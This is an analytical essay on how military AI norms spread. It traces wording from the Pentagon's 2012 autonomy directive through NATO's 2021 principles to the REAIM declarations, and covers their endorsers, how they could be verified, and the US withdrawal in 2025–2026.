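Some of the wording in today's declarations on military AI comes from an internal Pentagon directive. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles for AI that reuse some of the directive's language. The texts in between are public, so the wording is fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to find out whether any weapon or any officer's conduct changed during that time.

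### The Pentagon's rule for itself

The main rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has picked, such as one particular formation of tanks.)

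The rule requires less than many people assume. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and rejects a single fixed level of judgment for all weapons. The judgment may also come well before the attack. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of coast, rules out civilian radars, and sends a munition to circle there for a chosen hour and destroy any enemy radar of a certain type. That could satisfy the directive even though nobody looks at a radar before the munition strikes it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, human judgment over the use of force does not require a human "in the loop".

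Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, on top of the ordinary weapons review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, sets out roughly these steps:

1. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. It has to leave room for human judgment, keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers make a preliminary review.
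2. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts.
3. Before fielding, three senior officials check the test results, the training, and whether operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. Lawyers complete their review.
4. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the setting, the weapon needs both approvals again.

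The senior review has wide exceptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not people. This exemption seems to cover Patriot, the kind of weapon in which Bode and Watts saw human control shrinking. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The 2023 revision mostly changed details, and a Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". It limited the area of an attack as well as its duration, and exempted supervised weapons that defend drones. It also dropped a 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. Presumably a weapon built to do that would now count as autonomous and need the senior review.

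The directive applies to very few of the people an ally might hope to influence. It binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, not the CIA, which has also used armed drones overseas. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven, which recommends targets to people.

The directive also sets no requirements for foreign buyers. The department approves sales of autonomous weapons under its existing rules on protecting technology and disclosing secrets, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the United States loses exclusive control of such weapons once they leave the country. An ally could buy a weapon that had passed both reviews and use it in a way the reviewers never considered, without breaking any of the directive's rules.

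Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. As of March 2026, Pentagon officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has ordered annual reports through 2029 on approvals and deployments, as well as notice of any waiver, so some members may know.

Even a full list of refusals could understate the directive's effect, because the directive could also lead engineers to design more restrained weapons that nobody has to refuse. For example, an engineer who wants to avoid two rounds of senior review might add a step in which an operator picks the target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from both rounds.

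### Five principles become six

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They apply to both combat and non-combat work, according to *AI Ethical Principles*, a post by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed a draft in 2019, which officials softened. The draft, as summarised by ANSI (2019), the American standards institute, held people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development and use, and called on the department to try to "avoid" unintended bias. The final version omits outcomes and commits the department only to minimising bias.

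NATO's list of principles followed in October 2021. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes it as strongly reflecting the Pentagon's list, and a comparison of the two texts supports this.

| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Lawfulness: AI complies with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" | New |
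| Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability: "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | Same phrase, but no named group of people |
| Equitable: "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation: "proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets | New title, slightly wider |
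| Traceable: personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data are "auditable" | Explainability and traceability: AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | "Review" takes the place of "auditable" |
| Reliable: "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing across the life cycle | Reliability: "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing across the life cycle | Nearly identical, plus certification |
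| Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Governability: the same, with "appropriate human-machine interaction" | One addition |

Similar subjects alone would prove little, because many civilian bodies were publishing such lists at the time. The 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes most NATO members, also cover transparency, robustness and accountability. But two committees are unlikely to have independently chosen the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO says it drew on both allied approaches and work in international forums, so its principles could have both origins.

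In 2012, the American phrase referred to judgment "over the use of force". The 2020 principles left out the use of force because they had to cover payroll software as well as missiles, and NATO adopted the shorter version. NATO also changed the Pentagon's statement that its personnel "will exercise" judgment to one that AI applications "will be developed and used" with judgment, which doesn't specify who must exercise it. In Finnemore's terms, NATO's version is further from a norm and closer to a principle than the American one, which probably made it easier for the allies to accept.

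The inclusion of lawfulness is the best sign that European governments also influenced the common principles. The Pentagon had little need to list lawfulness as a principle, since separate directives already covered the law of war. Many European governments apply human rights law more widely in wartime than the United States does, and the phrase "as applicable" presumably let each government keep its own view.

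NATO calls the six principles a baseline for its members. Ministers endorsed them without the national ratification and reservations that go with a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG), so there is no record of which allies intended to carry them out. Poland tied its own promise to the NATO text. Britain published a different list of five principles in June 2022, and in November 2024 it issued JSP 936, an internal directive that gives duties to the people who build and run its defence AI. The directive comes closer to a norm, but it grew out of Britain's own list, and it is hard to say whether NATO had much influence on it.

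### Judgment or control

The allies have not agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control", which matters a great deal to some of them. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and many governments have since used it in UN talks in Geneva. Oktenli notes that expert bodies in NATO have used it too, although the United States rejects it.

People who ask for control usually want an operator who can follow an attack and intervene, while those who ask for judgment may be satisfied with a careful decision at the start, such as the commander's decision to send the munition after the radars. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the American case for judgment. In this view, the law of war already requires human judgment in telling soldiers from civilians and weighing the harm of an attack. A single standard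 for control could not suit both a ship's defences and a weapon over a city, and adversaries would ignore it. American officials also think that too much attention to controlling machines can obscure the responsibility of the people who use them.

In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. More than seventy states supported a binding standard that included human control. The American wording was close to what NATO had adopted in 2021, but European governments that had accepted similar wording at NATO evidently didn't think it was enough. A review conference that November produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

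It is unclear how much the choice between "control" and "judgment" would change what happens on a battlefield. Governments have defined control no more exactly than judgment, and the directive's limits on time and area would satisfy some definitions of control. Neither term specifies how long an officer must spend reviewing a target. Israeli officers using Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person, though the Israeli military disputes such accounts of how it chose targets. Those officers and a Polish officer who spends twenty minutes could all claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

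Oktenli considers a harder case in which two allies link their sensors and weapons into one system that works faster than a person can review. One ally requires a person to authorise each attack, and the other lets weapons choose targets inside an approved area. NATO's principles don't specify whose rule applies. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its rule in a machine-readable form, and that the shared system follow the strictest one and keep a log. In a NATO air campaign, by contrast, when one ally refuses a strike, a headquarters may offer it to another with looser rules. The proposal would let the most cautious government restrict the other allies' weapons, so less cautious governments would probably resist it.

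### Reassuring the programmers

NATO's principles were intended for technology companies as well as officers. Herzog and Kunertova describe them as "soft norms", informal codes that NATO cannot enforce, and argue that they serve partly to convince companies that NATO is an ethical customer. The alliance wants software from firms whose young staff are often reluctant to do military work. In October 2022 a group of robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponize their products, which prompted NATO officials to think about their own reputation. By April 2024 the alliance had published four codes, on AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, and biotechnology and human enhancement.

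A promise meant to impress suppliers could still restrain an army if the suppliers held the army to it. Some firms do have views about how their products are used. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic, an American AI company, refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. But programmers at a start-up can rarely see how an officer used their product, and NATO is poorly placed to find out for them because it has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor its members' compliance. Herzog and Kunertova warn that if some allies ignore the principles, NATO as a whole loses credibility.

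### The Review Board and its certificate

In October 2022 NATO's ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Judging by NATO's published summary of its terms, the board advises but does not approve or block systems. It writes toolkits and collects good practice. Within NATO's own commands and agencies, the people who run AI projects periodically assess how well they follow the principles. National governments may use the same tools if they wish. The terms also include a warning against raising "unnecessary barriers" to the quick adoption of AI.

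These self-assessments should therefore cover NATO's own Maven system, but they do not cover the version Poland bought unless Poland decides otherwise. NATO does not routinely publish the assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether one has ever led it to change or delay a project.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard. NATO planned it as a process standard, which examines how a team worked. An inspector might check whether the developers had recorded their tests, but would not certify that the software could tell a bus from a troop carrier. The board first met on 7 February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of staff slides from May 2024, does not include a finished standard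 in its list of the alliance's policy milestones.

The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion, though it includes events as minor as the launch of a pilot product catalogue. Herzog and Kunertova write in one passage that a "Responsible AI User certification" already backs the strategy, but in another they describe the board as starting work on a standard, which fits the timeline better. NATO may have finished the standard without publicizing it, but a certificate can't do much to reassure companies that haven't heard of it.

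NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles, called for faster adoption and gave testing a larger role. The 2021 strategy had said only that national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions, as Breaking Defense observed. The new one plans an alliance-wide testing system that draws on the test centres attached to DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups. DIANA had 182 such centres by March 2024. Testing is a promising way to make the principles concrete, because a laboratory can measure how often a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. In March 2026 a site in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems.

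Even so, NATO set firmer goals for adopting AI than for using it responsibly. The revised strategy calls for "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces, through commitments in NATO's defence planning. For responsible use, it calls for "a growing range" of standards, templates and tools, but sets no figure or deadline like those in the North Sea pledge. Allies may have to explain slow adoption to NATO's planners, but they face no comparable questions about careless use.

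### The AI Partnership for Defense and AUKUS

The Pentagon's AI office also brought together the AI Partnership for Defense, which first met in September 2020 with thirteen countries, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in 2021. Officials from the member countries discuss ethical principles, data and training.

The partnership is a forum for discussion and doesn't buy or approve weapons, so it could change a weapon only if a participant went home and argued for the change. Gheciu looked for this kind of persuasion in Central Europe, and researchers would need interviews to detect it. Israel's membership is a reason not to assume that it happened. If the reports about Lavender are right, Israeli officers still lacked a demanding standard for a proper check after three years in the partnership, though nobody knows what they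 would have done outside it.

AUKUS, the 2021 defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, went further and shared working AI. In April 2023 the three countries held a trial at Upavon in southern England, where drones and ground vehicles worked as a swarm to find and track military targets, including tanks. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying. Later that year they tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack in Australia. They also announced that their P-8 patrol aircraft would use shared algorithms to process data from sonar buoys.

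A shared model can contain an implicit rule. If British engineers set a model to flag a vehicle only when its confidence is at least 90%, an Australian crew that receives the model gets that threshold too, whether or not anyone discusses it. But the governments' public accounts of the trials concentrate on speed and on swapping models, and don't show which thresholds the teams chose, how often the models were wrong, or whether anyone held a model back because of its errors. If engineers in the three countries came to agree on when a model is good enough to use, that would be better evidence of a common norm than the wording of the six principles. Any such evidence is probably in test reports that the three governments have not published.

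## The military AI declarations of 2023 and 2024 and who signed them

AUKUS and the AI Partnership for Defense each brought together a small group of trusted partners. From 2023, the American, Dutch and South Korean governments sought support from many more states, and within nineteen months they had produced three non-binding texts on military AI. The joint Call to Action and the Political Declaration, which the United States presented in its own name, both came out on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. The Blueprint for Action followed at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024.

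### The Hague, February 2023

The Hague summit resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Governments that joined the Call to Action pledged appropriate safeguards and human oversight for AI systems, and agreed to share good practices. They also invited one another to draw up national strategies and principles, but set no deadline for these commitments and appointed nobody to check compliance.

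A law journal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), counts fifty-seven governments behind the Call to Action, though newspapers reported sixty or more. China and the United States both joined, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. The hosts had not invited Russia. Human rights experts complained that the text was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Those limits probably help explain why Beijing and Washington could both accept it.

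The Political Declaration was more specific, with twelve points, and no other state publicly endorsed it for more than eight months. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the United States as "largely speaking alone". NATO's members had already accepted much the same principles in October 2021, including careful use, testing and an off switch, so something other than the principles themselves was presumably putting them off.

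### The nuclear clause

The February text said states should maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to MarketBeat's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023). NATO's principles had no such rule, but the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule is demanding because the word "informing" extends it beyond the launch order to the warning systems. Software that judged on its own whether radar tracks were an attack, and gave the president only its conclusion, would arguably break it.

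In the revised text of November 2023, the United States removed the clause about who should decide to use nuclear weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that some states had seen the clause as legitimizing nuclear weapons and were reluctant to support the declaration. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the November version. A government that opposes any use of nuclear weapons would clearly have difficulty accepting a rule about who should decide to use them.

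Two other changes drew less attention. The February text, as quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*, included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase is missing from the November text, reprinted in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate care" and make "context-informed judgments". The November text also dropped the February call to discuss exports of military AI. For allies that share weapons, this may be a bigger loss than the nuclear clause, because the call was the only part of the pledge that addressed the transfer of technology.

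The nuclear rule continued to appear outside the Declaration. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, an arms-control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had publicly promised that only a human being would decide to use a nuclear weapon, and he invited China and Russia to promise the same. The Blueprint repeated the February wording that September, adding that it did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and China declined to endorse the document. But two months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower, since it covers the decision and not the warning systems, and China may have held this view all along. Still, of the rules on military AI, this one has the strongest claim to support from both allies and rivals, and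 alliances had little to do with it.

### Seoul, September 2024

The Blueprint contains twenty actions, under headings on AI's effect on peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. It covers weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its main sentence on the human role, quoted in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), reads "Appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", then refers to measures relating to both human judgment and human control. American and European diplomats had been arguing over whether to use "judgment" or "control".

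The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reported that sixty-one countries supported the Blueprint for Action on 10 September, and Palayer and Bruun later counted sixty-three. About thirty governments that had sent representatives to Seoul did not endorse it. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) called the Blueprint a step forward from the Call to Action but argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

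### What an outsider could check

The November Declaration lists ten measures, lettered A to J, so a reader can judge which of them a foreign diplomat, a journalist or an allied officer could verify.

| Measure | What states should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Whether a policy exists, if the government publishes it |
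| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep use lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Whether a review procedure exists, but rarely what a review concluded |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Whether a rule says which officials must approve |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | Very little without the data and the test results |
| E | Ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Almost nothing |
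| F | Make methods, data and documents open to audit by their own defence personnel | Whether such audits take place, if the government says so |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | Whether a course exists and what it covers |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | The stated use, if the maker or the buyer discloses it |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Test reports, which are usually secret |
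| J | Build in safeguards, such as a way to switch a system off | Whether the switch works, if someone offers a demonstration |

(Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.)

An outsider could partly check adoption, legal reviews, senior oversight and training, because they leave traces in public documents. Checking defined uses, testing and safeguards would require access to the system or its files. Bias and care are harder still to check, because the endorsing states never said how much bias is acceptable or how much care is required.

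The limit on audits is deliberate. A Lieber Institute commentary co-written by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the Declaration, explains that the audit measure does not require a state to open its audits to anyone outside its own defence establishment. It also notes that the measure on senior officials covers a system's development and deployment but not its use.

The endorsing states also made six commitments, including one to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This is the closest the Declaration comes to the reporting that helped the North Sea pledges work. But each government decides what information is appropriate, and the Declaration sets no standard form or deadline for releasing it.

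The Declaration is much broader in scope than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because it also covers software that only advises people. Breaking Defense cites Maven and Gospel, an Israeli targeting system, as examples of what the Declaration covers.

The measure on defined uses could also matter to buyers. Dean said the United States did not want countries to buy AI applications and then use them for something they were not designed to do. If an army bought software trained to find tanks in open country and used it to pick out gunmen in a city, that would go against the measure. The supplier could anticipate the misuse if the contract named the intended use. Such a term would be an ordinary end-use condition with the usual enforcement problems, but it would give the supplier something definite to ask about.

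### Who endorsed the Declaration

Endorsements came quickly after the United States revised the text. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced thirty-two endorsing states, apparently including the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a press release of 13 November, lists forty-five besides the United States, for a total of forty-six. That was one more than had supported the armed-drone declaration at its launch in 2016. The Department of Defense counted forty-seven on 22 November. The total reached fifty-three by mid-March 2024, fifty-four during a meeting later that month, and fifty-eight by the end of the year.

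Most states on the early list were formal American allies. In mid-November 2023 it included forty-five states besides the United States. Twenty-eight of them were in NATO, which then had thirty-one members, and another three, Australia, Japan and South Korea, have defence treaties with the United States. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members missing. Poland seems to have joined later, since *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) includes all EU states among the signatories. Five of the remaining fourteen were EU members outside NATO, including Sweden, which was waiting to join the alliance. The other nine included Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and San Marino.

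Later endorsers made the group more varied. Bahrain, the Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Ukraine had joined by March 2024. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (October 2024) also lists Ethiopia, Israel and Panama. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the endorsers were not a "usual suspects" list of the United States and NATO. That description fit the newcomers, but more than half of all the endorsers were still American allies.

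Buying American weapons was a weaker predictor of endorsing the declaration. Singapore, Morocco and Bahrain all fly American fighters and endorsed it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had both used American arms in Yemen. Saudi Arabia, a far larger customer than those three, had still not endorsed it by March 2024, according to Blaze Media's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, and the United Arab Emirates was not on the November 2023 list of endorsers.

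The states that matter most to the argument over these texts took quite different positions on them.

| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Political Declaration | Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No invitation | No | No invitation |
| India | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | Yes, between March and October 2024 | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, between November 2023 and March 2024 | Yes |

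In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader and vaguer resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed it in the spirit of the Blueprint. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Five states abstained, including Saudi Arabia and Ethiopia, though Ethiopia had endorsed the American declaration only months earlier.

### Ukraine and Israel

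Rubryka's *Ukraine dominates battlefield technology development and testing on global stage* (2024) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2024 that forty-six countries, including Ukraine, had signed the Declaration the year before. However, the State Department's release lists forty-six countries without Ukraine. Ukraine must have joined in the four months after the release, because Breaking Defense counted it among the fifty-three endorsing countries just before the March meeting. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Ukraine confirmed that it had endorsed the Declaration and supported both the Call to Action and the Blueprint. ThePrint reported that Ukraine also signed the 2026 summit document, which the United States did not sign.

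Ukraine and Israel were missing from the first list, but both endorsed the Declaration within a year. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* had suggested that they held back because they were already using AI in their wars. That was a reasonable guess, but both countries were still fighting when they endorsed the Declaration, so the delay may have had more ordinary causes. Israel had been at war for less than four weeks when Harris made her announcement, and its diplomats had more urgent work.

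If the two governments hesitated over what endorsing the declaration would require of them, they evidently decided that it was little. None of the ten measures limits how fast an army may choose targets or how many it may choose, or sets a minimum time that anyone must spend on each. Both governments also relied on American weapons, which gave them a reason to endorse that had nothing to do with AI. Endorsing also let Ukraine contrast itself with Russia, and its ministry emphasized that Russia had not signed.

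Israel accepted the American Declaration but turned down the Blueprint, which contains the word "control". In its submission to the UN, Israel argued that AI may help armies follow the law of war and that governments should not stigmatize it. This argument fits the Declaration well, since endorsing states agree to consider how AI could protect civilians. Press reports on Israel's Lavender system appeared in April 2024, around the time Israel was deciding whether to endorse the Declaration. There is no public sign that endorsing it changed how Israeli officers used such systems.

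Ukraine expresses more concern in its submission, warning that armies may put immature AI into weapons too quickly, that poor target identification could then kill more civilians, and that no multilateral framework controls the spread of such weapons. These warnings are striking from a government with strong reasons to hurry, but they are the views of diplomats and don't describe how Ukrainian drone crews act.

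### The Maryland plenary

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, near Washington. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) counts 161 representatives from sixty countries, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), forty-six of these countries had endorsed the Declaration and fourteen came as observers. Eight of the fifty-four endorsers therefore did not attend.

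The closed-door sessions drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice. Its staff demonstrated the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online guides for project teams that the department had made public in November 2023. The sessions repeatedly covered bias, including the risk that skewed data could lead a system to mistake civilians for fighters. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was not to impose American standards and that others had expertise too, above all Ukraine, which has used AI in combat. If so, the United States would also learn from a country it supplies with weapons.

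The participants divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, leaving out the general promise to adopt the principles:

- The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which took defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, covering care, training and documents that auditors can follow.
- Austria, without a partner, led one on oversight, which took legal reviews, the role of senior officials and unintended bias.

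The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. American officials hoped the meetings would continue annually and indefinitely, hosted by other endorsing states. The groups do not seem to have made any common standard or template public.

### What governments changed at home

Mortelmans said the Declaration was about "state practice" and "not just a piece of paper". Public evidence of new practice is scarce. At the plenary, South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described policies they were developing to carry out the measures, but the university's account gives no details. Kenya's defence minister promised to implement the Blueprint, according to ADF Magazine. In an answer published that April by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish government gave its attendance at the Hague summit and the plenary as examples of its work on the subject. No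 government seems to have credited any of the three texts with a new weapons review, a new training course or a cancelled system.

Many of the best-prepared endorsers had also started before there was anything to endorse.

The United States adopted its ethical principles in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before it launched the Declaration. Steene and Chris Jenks trace the Declaration's measure on bias to one of those principles, and cite the directive's senior reviews as an example of the measure on oversight. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024, but Grantland and colleagues describe this as carrying out a 2019 strategy. Ukraine's government approved a national AI plan in 2020. Britain issued its internal directive on defence AI a year after endorsing the Declaration, so the Declaration could have influenced it, but the directive grew out of Britain's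 own earlier list. These cases look much more like selection than influence.

The Declaration's effect might show up in states' legal reviews of new weapons. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to conduct these reviews, but only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure for them. If an endorser had no procedure in 2023 and created one in 2024, citing the Declaration, that would be evidence that the pledge had an effect. No such case is known. The most likely candidates are smaller states with few lawyers to spare, such as Liberia or Malawi, which the United States said it wanted to help.

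The Declaration may have had modest effects on bureaucracies. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the invitation to Maryland had forced governments to work out which agencies should deal with military AI. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in October 2024 that allies were using the Pentagon's responsible-AI resources.

Paul Robards, who was in charge of data integration at the Australian defence department, gave DefenseScoop a franker reason for signing, calling it part of "building trust with our partners and allies". In other words, Australia signed at least partly to show that it was a good ally. That motive can support a norm, but only if some conduct follows from it.

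### Rules, talk and the missing treaty

The case for declarations like these predates them. In the *Washington Quarterly* in 2021, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued for confidence-building measures on military AI, steps such as exchanging information that make accidents and misread intentions less likely. The idea comes from the Cold War. In 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and rules for their naval ships operating close together. The workshop report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed that governments add such measures for large general-purpose models to their existing commitments, including the Political Declaration. Dean argued that states seldom get the chance to write rules for a revolutionary technology while it is still new, and that they should take it.

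Confidence-building is most useful between states that distrust each other, but the states in the Declaration mostly don't. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the Maryland meeting a voluntary "hodgepodge of nations". "This is about information sharing not policymaking," he said, and the countries whose military AI ought to worry Americans most were not there. One reply is that willing states can start a norm and draw in others later. China's record so far suggests otherwise, since it joined the vague text of 2023 but refused the more detailed one of 2024. But Montgomery may be too dismissive of information sharing, because allies who have seen each other's test methods can more easily notice when one of them tests inadequately.

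Groups campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons make the more serious complaint that nonbinding declarations take the place of binding treaties. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. American officials denied this. One told Breaking Defense that the talks in Geneva were important, but that disagreement there should not stop states from making progress elsewhere. The Declaration includes a clause stating that it does not prejudice discussions in other forums.

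The campaigners are probably right about what Washington wanted. The United States had long preferred "responsible use" to a ban, and CNAS describes the Declaration as an American attempt to set the tone of the debate while others called for an international regime. The Dutch case also supports the campaigners' view, since the Dutch parliament had asked for work on a treaty but got a summit and a statement.

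Austria is the best evidence against them, because endorsing the softer Declaration evidently did not make it give up on stronger rules. It took charge of a working group under the Declaration, but in April 2024, a month after the plenary, it also hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna with delegates from 144 countries. That autumn it put forward a UN resolution on the subject. The Dutch also stayed in the Geneva talks, which one of their ambassadors chaired. Those talks were stuck because they worked by consensus, which gave the United States and Russia a veto years before anyone had drafted a declaration.

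## The United States leaves the declarations, 2025–2026

By the end of 2024, fifty-eight states had endorsed the American declaration on military AI. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and over the next thirteen months his administration let the declaration's meetings lapse, voted against a UN resolution similar to one the United States had sponsored a year earlier, and did not endorse the next summit text. If the allies had supported responsible use only to match Washington's position, they should have started to leave too. Most stayed, though the positions of seven, mostly in eastern Europe and the Balkans, are less clear.

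### How Washington stepped back

The Political Declaration's own process was the first to stop. Its three working groups were due to report to a second plenary in 2025, but according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped when the administration changed. Other governments led two of the groups, but there is no public sign that either continued without the United States.

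On 6 November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It had supported a similar text in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The first draft of that earlier text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists the United States among twenty-two sponsors. The other twenty-one also sponsored the 2025 resolution.

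On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy. Just Security reports that it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and constrains AI only by a standard of "any lawful use". On a strict reading, that standard keeps lawfulness, the first of NATO's six principles, and makes the other five optional. For example, a commander may lawfully use a model whose workings nobody can explain, but NATO's principles call for AI that people can appropriately understand.

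In February the United States sent a much smaller delegation to the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, than to the one in Seoul, and did not endorse the outcome. In June it did not attend the UN's first meeting on military AI.

### The American reasons

The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared that the resolution would move the world towards centralized control of a critical technology and of American soldiers. It argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

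The resolution was mild and, in practice, mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva that had no power to decide anything. But the Americans objected to where the talks might lead, with some reason. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had recommended a dedicated process on military AI, and according to Just Security, the Geneva meeting was probably preparing the way for a formal working group.

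The delegation defended its country's record on responsible use. It called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, and pointed out that the US military had been the first to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI. It also welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a government that defends itself this way still accepts that others may expect restraint of it, so on this reading the dispute was over who sets the rules.

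That explanation accounts for the vote but not for the rest of the American record. The Political Declaration was a non-binding American initiative outside the UN, yet the administration let its process stop. The REAIM summits are also outside the UN. Other motives must have mattered, and the January strategy suggests one, since an administration that regards earlier policy as utopian has little reason to have its diplomats promote it. Klare connects the vote with Trump's talk of a "race" for global dominance in AI, in which any shared rule could look like a handicap.

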